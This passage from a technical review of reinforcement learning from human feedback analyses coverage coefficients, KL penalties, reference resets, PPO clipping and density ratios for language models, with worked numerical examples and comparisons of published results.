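$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_t)\;\le\;c\,\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\;\big\|\nabla J(\pi_t)\big\|.$$

A small gradient implies small regret when the ratio is moderate, but when the ratio is 2,000, the policy can be almost stationary and still far from optimal. REINFORCE recovers in this example, but its expected reward does not reach 0.99 until step 7,364.

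The KL penalty acts too late. At the low point, the odds of the best response against the near-best one are 360 times lower than under the base model, so the penalty's pull towards the original odds is $0.042\times\log 360\approx0.25$, about as strong as the reward difference of 0.2. After ten steps, the pull was only 0.05. With a larger $\beta$, the penalty would act sooner, but 0.042 is already about the largest value that keeps the penalised optimum's regret below 0.01. With $\beta=1.28$, the optimum would have an expected reward of only 0.47.

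### The lower bound

Huang and colleagues' theorem uses a harder version of the same problem. The best response has reward 1 and probability 1/6 under the base model, so the base model's response coverage is 6. A near-best response has reward $1-3\varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon\le1/64$, and probability 1/3. About $1/\varepsilon$ worthless responses share the remaining probability.

The result holds for any penalty weight $\beta>0$ and any fixed learning rate $\alpha\le1/5$. If REINFORCE reaches a regret of $\varepsilon$ and stays there, its response coverage must first have worsened to between $\frac17e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$ and $3e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$. Expected reward rises at every step of this decline. The total number of gradient steps is at least

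$$\frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $\alpha=1/5$, the coverage coefficient exceeds 10 billion and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Best-of-$N$ achieves the same regret with 51 draws. Without a penalty, the lower bound on the number of steps is even larger, of order $e^{1/(16\varepsilon)}/\alpha$.

This failure occurs because expected reward is not a concave function of the logits. The gradients are exact and each response has its own parameter, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses can explain it.

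The delay loses little reward in this construction, though. A policy stuck on the near-best response has a regret of $3\varepsilon$, so for $\varepsilon=0.0001$ the 57 billion steps improve the reward by only about 0.0002. The loss is larger in the example with rewards of 1 and 0.8, but the delay there is thousands of steps rather than billions.

### Small steps from a moving reference

A strong penalty keeps the policy close to its reference, where the ratio in the gradient inequality stays moderate. But if the reference is always the base model, the policy cannot improve much. Huang and colleagues' solution, approximate policy mirror descent (APMD), alternates between two operations:

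1. Set the reference to the latest policy $\pi_t$.
2. Train for several steps towards the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$, which is proportional to $\pi_t\exp(r/\beta)$. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$.

REBEL also has this structure, and as its analysis showed, the changes multiply from round to round. In the example with 102 responses, Huang and colleagues use $\beta=1.28$. The exact target of the first round raises the probability of the best response from 6.25 to 10.0 per cent. About 30 exact rounds bring the expected reward to 0.99, and the best response never loses probability. With gradient steps, the method reaches 0.99 after 2,911 steps at 100 steps per round, or 520 steps at ten per round. REINFORCE takes 7,364.

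Resetting the reference after every gradient step would leave the KL penalty with no effect, because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference and each step would be an ordinary REINFORCE step. The penalty therefore needs a few steps between resets. Huang and colleagues note that one to four steps per batch are common in practice, and their theory suggests taking more.

If every round is exact, the regret after $T$ rounds is at most $\beta\log C/T$, so coverage affects the number of rounds only through its logarithm. With approximate rounds, the final policy's regret is at most $\beta\log(2C)/T$, provided that each $\pi_{t+1}$ is within

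$$\frac{1}{64\,C\,T^2\log(eT)}$$

of its target in KL divergence. REBEL's theorem gives no such bound for the final policy.

The theorem requires each round of training to be very accurate. For $C=6$, $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, training takes 249 rounds, and each must end within about $6\times10^{-9}$ nats of its target. If they all do, the theorem guarantees that, for at least 80 per cent of prompts, every policy in the sequence gives optimal responses at least half as often as the base model did. The run with ten steps per round suggests that much less accuracy can be enough, at least in a small example.

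### Stale batches and clipping

Density ratios to three policies affect policy-gradient training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the reference, usually a frozen copy of the starting model, from the policy that generated the batch, which changes during training. Resets change the reference too, so the ratio to the base model becomes a separate quantity. The table gives the best response's ratios in the 102-response example after 30 exact rounds, assuming the batch was generated five rounds earlier.

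| Compared with | Ratio | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The policy that wrote the batch | 1.06 | Noise in the estimated gradient |
| The latest reference | 1.008 | The penalty and the difficulty of the round |
| The base model | 15 | The accuracy of a reward model trained on the base model's responses |

Generating a batch requires a lot of compute, so most systems take several gradient steps on each one. After the first step, the batch comes from an older policy. Cao and colleagues ask which corrections leave the optimal policy unchanged when the data come from another policy $\mu$. They find only two such corrections within a broad class of policy-gradient updates.

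One way to correct for sampling from the old policy $\mu$ is to weight each response by the full ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, known as an importance weight. This gives the right gradient on average, but the weight is a product over tokens and can vary greatly. If the squared ratio for each token averages 1.01 under the old policy, independently of the other tokens, the squared ratio for a 500-token response averages about 145. The average squared ratio for a response is $C_1$, so the coefficient that measures how far reward errors can grow also measures the noise in importance-weighted estimates.

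The other is a KL penalty with the right baseline, the number an algorithm subtracts from each reward. At the KL-regularised optimum, the penalised reward $r-\beta\log(\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same for every response to a prompt. If the baseline is the batch average of this reward, the difference is zero for every response. The gradient is then zero whichever policy generated the batch, so no importance weights are needed. The same property lets REBEL and the Kimi methods train on an old batch without weights, since their squared losses compare log ratios with rewards directly.

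Leaving the optimum unchanged does not guarantee that training will find it. The batch-average baseline still requires all-policy coverage unless a small constant shift, proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, makes the method pessimistic. This shift has the same effect as a supervised term that raises the probability of the responses in the batch.

PPO uses importance weights but clips them. Suppose a response has probability 0.001 under the old policy, appears once in a batch of 100 and earns the maximum reward of 1. Under a new policy that gives this response half the time, its importance weight is 500, so it adds $500/100=5$ to the estimated expected reward, even though the true value cannot exceed 1. Capping the weight at 7.4 reduces this contribution to 0.074.

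Huang and colleagues analyse PPO-Lite, a simplified version of PPO with clipping and a KL penalty to the latest policy. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, they clip the weights to the range from $e^{-2R/\beta}$ to $e^{2R/\beta}$, the narrowest range certain to leave the target policy unclipped. The number of responses needed then depends on these limits and not on how large the weights become during training, so the guarantee applies to any policy class that contains the targets. The guarantee assumes that the optimiser nearly maximises the clipped objective, which may be difficult because the objective has kinks at the limits.

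A stronger penalty therefore goes with tighter clipping. The range is 0.14 to 7.4 for $\beta=R$ and 0.82 to 1.22 for $\beta=10R$. The second range is close to PPO's typical limits of 0.8 and 1.2, but PPO usually clips the ratio for each token, while the theorem is about the ratio for a whole response.

The penalty determines the target and keeps it close to the reference, and clipping does not replace it. Huang and colleagues leave open whether clipping alone can preserve coverage. Drawing a fresh batch at every step removes the importance weights, but it does not replace the penalty either, because the policy can still lose its best responses, as happens with REINFORCE even when the gradients are exact.

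### Guarantees for PPO, GRPO and Kimi-style training

The next table summarises Huang and colleagues' guarantees for reaching a regret of $\varepsilon$, omitting logarithmic factors, constants and the scale of the rewards. Except for PPO-Lite, the results are for softmax policies over $d$ fixed features, with rewards linear in the same features.

| Method | Penalty $\beta$ | Gradient steps | Responses |
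|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | Fixed | $C/\varepsilon^3$ | $dC/\varepsilon^3$ |
| PPO-Lite | Fixed | Not bounded | $C\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ |
| Kimi, average reward as baseline | Grows as $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ | $C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $dC^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
| Kimi, estimated log-normaliser | Fixed | $C/\varepsilon^3$ | $dC^{3/2}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| REBEL, both responses from $\pi_t$ | Fixed | $C/\varepsilon^3$ | $C/\varepsilon^3$ |

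The two PPO versions also serve as simplified models of GRPO, which uses the same importance-weighted objective. They use raw rewards, so they do not show the effect of GRPO's comparison of rewards within a group.

The proof for PPO without clipping follows the gradient inequality. A similar inequality holds within each round, but its ratio compares the round's target with the current policy. If $\beta$ matches the scale of the rewards, this ratio is at most $e^4\approx55$ and the importance weights are at most $e^8\approx3{,}000$ in every round, however far the policy has moved from the base model.

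The Kimi variants differ in how they estimate the normalising constant. Using the average reward biases each round towards the old policy. The loss equals the squared error that one wants to minimise plus

$$\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t\,\|\,\pi)^2\big].$$

Collecting more responses does not remove this bias, which requires a stronger penalty and therefore more rounds. Estimating the constant directly allows larger steps but takes about $1/\varepsilon$ extra responses per prompt. These are used only to compute the baseline, so a system can generate them in parallel.

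All of these counts are polynomial in $C$ and $1/\varepsilon$ but still large. For $C=6$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $C/\varepsilon^3$ is six million, compared with at most 600 draws per prompt for best-of-$N$. But training is done only once, while best-of-$N$ needs new draws for every prompt.

### Whether the reference should move

Kim and colleagues object to moving the reference. They consider REBEL flawed because its repeated updates concentrate the policy on the highest-scoring response, and they advise against resetting the reference in on-policy DPO.

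The mathematics in the two papers is consistent, but their goals differ. Suppose the base model gives two responses equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. Judges prefer the higher-reward response 73 per cent of the time, and the KL-regularised optimum also gives it 73 per cent of the time. The table below compares one round of exact optimisation with ten.

| Rounds | Probability of the better response | Regret in plain reward | KL from the policy to the optimum |
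|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.31 |

Ten rounds are nearly perfect for Huang and colleagues, who want to maximise reward. Kim and colleagues instead want to reproduce the KL-regularised optimum, whose probabilities reflect how strongly judges prefer one response to another. One round achieves this exactly, and the next nine move the policy away from it.

How much variety the policy loses depends on the reward. If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, exact updates preserve the base model's odds between correct answers, so the policy does not collapse onto one of them. But a learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. With enough rounds, even a difference of 0.001 would determine which response the policy gives, though a difference that small may be pure error.

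A learner can move the reference and still aim for a fixed target. Kim and colleagues' calibrated version of REBEL does this by subtracting $c\log(\pi_t/\pi_0)$ from the reward in each round, where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $0<c\le\beta$. REBEL's summarisation runs subtracted the same kind of term. In both cases, exact updates converge to a KL-regularised optimum with penalty weight $c$. The final policy therefore depends on $c$, while $\beta$ sets the step size. If $c=\beta$, one exact round reaches the target, and the method is equivalent to using a fixed reference. With a smaller $c$, the policy can approach the target in small steps, as Huang and colleagues recommend, without collapsing onto one response. Their theorem does not cover this version, because the adjusted reward changes each round.

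Two papers disagree about whether online DPO, which samples from the current policy but keeps the base model as its reference, loses coverage. Huang and colleagues consider it prone to coverage collapse because its loss has the same solution as the fixed-penalty objective. But Huang and colleagues' lower bound covers only gradient ascent on the penalised reward, and another method can take a different path to the same solution. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO gains coverage, but their proof requires the target's responses to vary by a minimum amount. As $\beta$ shrinks, the target concentrates on one response and the guarantee weakens. Neither paper establishes how online DPO behaves when $\beta$ is small.

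Experiments give some support for moving the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank. The remedy was to periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy. Each replacement also restarted the optimiser, which may account for part of the benefit.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, using a learned reward model. One run reset the reference in each iteration. Another kept the original reference but reduced the penalty to $\beta/i$ in iteration $i$, which gives the same target if every iteration converges. Reducing the penalty worked better than keeping it fixed, but resetting the reference worked better still. Since the targets were the same, the difference must have come from the path the policy took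 during training. This fits Huang and colleagues' theory, although the paper's own explanation is that the penalty keeps the policy in a region where the reward model has proved accurate.

Resets cannot correct a wrong reward model. In the 102-response example, the response with reward 1 could just as well be one that the reward model overrates. Preserving coverage would then bring the policy to that response sooner, whereas REINFORCE would spend thousands of steps on the response with reward 0.8. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeekMath's training procedure resets the reference whenever it retrains the reward model. If the new training data include responses from the current policy, the retraining keeps the reward model accurate on the kinds of responses the policy now produces.

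## How large the ratios are for language models

In the three-response examples, coverage coefficients never exceeded 100. They are many orders of magnitude larger for complete responses from real models, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens.

### Growth with length

A 1 per cent increase at each of 1,000 tokens multiplies a response's probability by about 21,000. No policy can do this for every response, since probabilities add up to one, but the average ratio can grow just as fast. Let $w_h$ be the ratio for the first $h$ tokens and $r_h$ the ratio for token $h$ given the text before it. Then

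$$\mathbb E_\mu[w_h^2]=\mathbb E_\mu\Big[w_{h-1}^2\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[r_h^2\mid x,y_{1:h-1}\big]\Big].$$

If the inner average is $1+a$ after every prefix, $C_1$ is $(1+a)^H$ for a response of $H$ tokens. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, derive this for independent steps and describe the same problem in molecular simulation and climate science. With $a=0.01$, $C_1$ is about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens and about $10^{43}$ at 10,000. KL divergence adds up over tokens instead of multiplying, so 0.01 nats per token totals 10 nats at 1,000 tokens and 100 at 10,000.

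Length can also make a bound useless when two policies barely differ. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) evaluates the classical trust-region bound, which limits the error from training on a slightly older policy's responses. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, the bound is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The bound is this large because its proof makes it grow with the square of the length. The divergence over the whole response is at most 0.41 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the two policies' expected rewards differ by at most 0.45.

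### What measured KL divergences imply

Since $e^{\mathrm{KL}}\le C_1$, any published KL divergence gives a lower bound on $C_1$. Song and colleagues trained summarisation policies with DPO and HyPO whose KL divergences from the reference policy were between 27 and 69 nats. $C_1$ is therefore at least about $5\times10^{11}$ for the closest policy and $9\times10^{29}$ for the furthest. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the policies diverged from the reference by at least 0.5 to 1.3 nats per token. The standard deviation between training runs was 2.3 nats for the closest policy, which changes its lower bound by a factor of ten in either direction.

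Suppose we want to guarantee matching the closest of these policies, using comparisons sampled from the reference. The change-of-distribution inequality allows the reward error to grow by a factor of about 750,000, so keeping the average error under that policy below 0.1 would require a root-mean-square error of about $10^{-7}$ under the reference. With 61,000 comparisons, the size of UltraFeedback, and all constants dropped, the bound $\sqrt{C_1/n}$ is about 3,000, which is uninformative for a reward between 0 and 1.

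With 61,000 comparisons and an error of 0.1, $C_1$ can be at most about 610, so the comparator must be within 6.4 nats of the sampling distribution. That allows 0.12 nats per token for a 53-token summary and 0.006 for a 1,000-token response. Including the constants for the range of the rewards and the size of the reward class would reduce these figures further.

Training can still succeed when these ratios are large. In the REBEL experiments, PPO's 2.8-billion-parameter policy also ended 27 nats from its base model, yet its win rate was 67 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the base model. When an upper bound is too large to be useful, the true error may be large or small, because a real reward model's errors need not follow the worst-case pattern. Lower bounds on the number of comparisons describe the hardest problem in a class, often one where knowing the reward of one response doesn't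 help predict the reward of another.

Much of the ratio may also be unrelated to reward. Suppose a policy always opens with a phrase that the base model uses in one response in a million, then continues as the base model would. Its $C_1$ is a million, but if the reward model's error does not depend on the opening, both policies have the same average error.

The calculation also uses the reference policy as a stand-in for the data. In TL;DR, people and other models wrote the compared summaries, so the coefficient relative to the actual data could be larger or smaller.

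### Ratios for states and actions

Theories of multi-step reinforcement learning usually avoid ratios for whole trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions. Let $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ and takes action $a$ there. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare two coefficients:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{d^\mu(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^\pi_h(s,a)}{d^\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

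$C_{\text{sa}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$. Each $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that pass through $s$ and $a$ at step $h$, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio between their corresponding terms. $C_{\text{sa}}$ can also be far smaller. For example, suppose a task has 20 steps, one state per step and two actions. If the policy that collected the data picks each action with probability 1/2 and the comparator always takes the first action, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2 and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{20}$, about a million.

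Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the smaller coefficient can be enough even when judges see only whole trajectories. Their algorithm, OPAC, fits a reward for each step to these judgements and trains a policy against a pessimistic estimate of its value. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and a noisy total score for each of $n$ trajectories, the regret is of order

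$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi^*)}{n}},$$

up to logarithms, and no algorithm can improve on the factor $H^2$. For comparisons between trajectories, the bound has the same form but includes constants from the preference model. These constants depend on the preference curve over total rewards from 0 to $H$. The Bradley–Terry curve flattens exponentially, so they probably grow exponentially with $H$ unless the total reward stays within a fixed range.

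When judgements cover whole trajectories, errors at different steps might cancel in the data but not under a new policy. Jia and colleagues rule this out when the data come from a Markov policy, which looks only at the current state. Given that state, the past is independent of the future, so errors before and after a commonly visited state cannot reliably cancel, and the total error on each side must be nearly constant. The new policy can reach the remaining, poorly estimated states at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as the policy that generated the data.

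Zhan and colleagues proved that per-step coverage is not enough for comparisons of trajectories, even when the total reward is a sum over steps. The Markov assumption may explain the difference. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a choice of left or right, and the data contain only left-then-right and right-then-left, equally often. Each choice appears half the time at each step, so a policy that always goes left has $C_{\text{sa}}=2$. But the two trajectories in the data have equal total rewards whether left is worth 1 and right 0, or the reverse, so no number of comparisons between them can determine whether going left twice is better than going right twice. A Markov policy that chose evenly at each step would also produce those two trajectories.

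The total reward must also be a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show that if a trajectory succeeds only when every step is right, a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories even when $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2. Nearly every trajectory fails, and the learner cannot tell from a failure which step was wrong. With 30 steps and a million trajectories, the expected regret is at least 0.249 in the worst case.

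For a language model that generates token by token, the two coefficients are equal, because the state already contains all the text so far. Only one path leads to each state, and the probability of the prompt cancels:

$$\frac{d^\pi_h(s_h,a_h)}{d^\mu_h(s_h,a_h)}=\frac{\pi(y_{1:h}\mid x)}{\mu(y_{1:h}\mid x)}.$$

At the last token, this is the ratio for the complete response, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at least $C_{\text{traj}}$. It is also never larger, so the two are equal. In the 20-step task, including all earlier choices in the state would raise $C_{\text{sa}}$ from 2 to $2^{20}$.

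State–action ratios can help only if different prefixes lead to the same state. For example, an agent that edits files might produce the same files after many different conversations. Treating the files as the state would require the policy and the reward to depend on the files alone, which is a strong assumption for a model that reads the whole conversation.

### Features shared between responses

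Through shared features, data on one response can give information about another, even when no two prefixes lead to the same state. Zhu and colleagues' coefficient for linear rewards uses features in this way, as does Kim and colleagues' comparison of feature variances in on-policy DPO. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have features $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$, and the data contain only the first two, so the third has an infinite density ratio. If the first two appear equally often, the third response's feature coefficient $\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi$, where $M$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data, is only 10. The first two each have a coefficient of 2.

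The advantage of using features grows with response length. Suppose responses have 200 sentences and the reward is linear in two features: the share of sentences that cite a source and the share with a formal tone. Under the base model, each sentence has each property with a probability of 50 per cent, independently. Training raises both probabilities to 60 per cent.

| Coefficient | 200 sentences | 400 sentences |
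|---|---|---|
| $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ | 3,100 | 9.9 million |
| $C_1$ | 6.5 million | $4\times10^{13}$ |
| $C_\infty$ | $5\times10^{31}$ | $2\times10^{63}$ |
| Feature coefficient | 16 | 32 |

Here the feature coefficient is the squared shift in the two averages, measured in standard deviations under the base model. Doubling the length doubles the feature coefficient but squares the other three. If the reward model's error is linear in the two features and we remove the constant that cannot be determined from comparisons, the average error under the trained policy is at most four times the root mean square error under the base model. The bound from $C_1$ allows a factor of about 2,550.

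Using the smaller coefficient assumes that the same linear formula still holds for the trained policy's responses. Suppose nearly all the base model's citations are genuine, but training leads the policy to invent them. The feature counts both kinds, so its coefficient is still 16. The reward model has learned to score citations highly, so it overrates the invented ones. The density ratio, however, is large for these responses because the base model rarely wrote them.

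Extrapolation works when the assumption is true. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 features and a linear reward, and trained on comparisons of only the first 50. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50. For a neural network, nobody knows in advance which features determine the reward, and the features change during training.

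### Estimating coverage from samples

$C_1$ is hard to measure because a few rare responses with huge ratios can account for most of the average. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) contrasts $C_1$ with the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio, so these responses affect it less.

The policy in the earlier example copies the base model, except that 1 per cent of the time it gives a response with base probability $10^{-8}$. Its $C_1$ is about 10,000. A thousand samples from the base model would almost certainly miss that response. Every ratio would then be 0.99, and the estimate of $C_1$ would be $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$, below its minimum possible value of 1. A thousand samples from the policy itself would include the response about ten times and give a roughly correct estimate.

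Sampling from the trained policy is not always enough either. In the 200-sentence example, most of $C_1$ comes from responses in which each property appears in about 69 per cent of sentences. Only about one response in 10,000 from the trained policy is that extreme, so an estimate of $C_1$ averaged over 1,000 responses will usually be too low. The same 1,000 responses would estimate the KL divergence with a standard error of only 0.13 nats. A measured KL can therefore show that coverage is poor, but coverage may still be poor when a sample contains no large ratios.

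Using importance weights to evaluate one policy with another policy's responses raises the same difficulty. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) expresses the required number of samples in terms of $C_1$, with $n$ reweighted responses about as informative as $n/C_1$ responses from the target policy. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient in a fairly general setting. The first requirement is larger because rare, huge weights can inflate the mean squared error even when most estimates are accurate. Even with only $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples, evaluating the closest summarisation policy with samples from the reference would take about $5\times10^{11}$ responses.

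Extreme ratios also affect the KL penalty during training. To keep training stable, many implementations clip each log ratio $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the combined effect on the estimated objective by

$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\big[\max\{|\ell|-\tau,\,0\}\big],$$

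plus the error of the reward model. The first term is sampling noise, where $\alpha$ falls as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The second is the change that clipping makes to the objective, which more samples cannot reduce. Setting the derivative with respect to $\tau$ to zero shows that the best threshold clips a fraction $2\alpha$ of the log ratios. With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each and 95 per cent confidence, that is 14 per cent. With 100,000 prompts it is 1.4 per cent.

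A poorly chosen threshold can remove most of the penalty. With $\tau=20$ and $\beta=0.05$, if the average log ratio is 69 nats, the clipped penalty is at least 2.45 too small, which is more than the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1.

Tang, Chen and He also allow the prompts in the preference data to come from a different distribution, $\rho_{\text{label}}$, than the prompts $\rho$ that the trained model receives. The coefficient for prompts and responses together is then at most the product of two factors:

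$$\Big(1+\chi^2(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\text{label}})\Big)\;\times\;\max_x\Big(1+\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

The square root of this coefficient multiplies the reward error directly. The coefficient's first factor measures prompt shift and its second measures policy shift. If programming questions make up 10 per cent of the labelled prompts but half of the prompts in use, and nothing else about the prompts differs, the first factor is 2.8. Labelling more programming questions would reduce it. Reducing the second factor requires labels for responses closer to those of the current policy.

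The second factor uses the worst prompt, so one badly covered prompt can make the product much larger than the true coefficient. For the summarisation policies, the second factor is at least $5\times10^{11}$, so a prompt shift like the one in the example would hardly matter by comparison.

### Where trained models depart from their base

A ratio can be large without a change at every token. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. SimpleRL used GRPO, while DAPO clipped less tightly and had no KL penalty. At each position in a trained model's responses to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that model's next-token distribution and the base model's, a symmetric measure that never exceeds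 0.69.

The divergence was near zero at more than 98 per cent of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83 per cent for DAPO. On average, it was highest near the start of a response and rose slightly again towards the end. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

The team then let one model write the response but took some tokens from the other, only at positions where the two distributions differed substantially. The table gives the average number of tokens that actually changed per response and the accuracy on AIME 2024 in per cent.

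| Main model | Source of the new tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 | 8.2 | Above 25 |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 | 25.5 | Below 8.3 |
| Base | DAPO | 280 | 8.2 | Above 44 |
| DAPO | Base | 173 | 44.8 | Below 8.5 |

These replacements made up at most about a tenth of each response but recovered or erased the whole gain from training. Changing the probabilities of so few tokens can also produce a huge density ratio. If a model doubles the probability of 38 tokens in a response and changes nothing else, the response becomes $2^{38}$ times as likely, or about $3\times10^{11}$. The ratio in this case depends on the number of changed tokens, not on the length of the response.

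Most of the changes favoured tokens that were already likely under the base model. At positions where the two models diverged substantially, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 90 per cent of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80 per cent for DAPO. This suggests that many of the token ratios are moderate, although even the base model's second-ranked token can be very unlikely when the first has nearly all the probability.

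The pattern may not carry over to preference training, because both models were trained on checkable answers. The results also do not give a value for $C_1$, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence has an upper limit and the team computed it only over tokens likely enough to be eligible for sampling. In the summarisation policy that ended 69 nats from its reference, the changes cannot have been both rare and small. If only a tenth of its 53 tokens had changed, each changed token would have needed to contribute about 13 nats, a ratio of more than 400,000.
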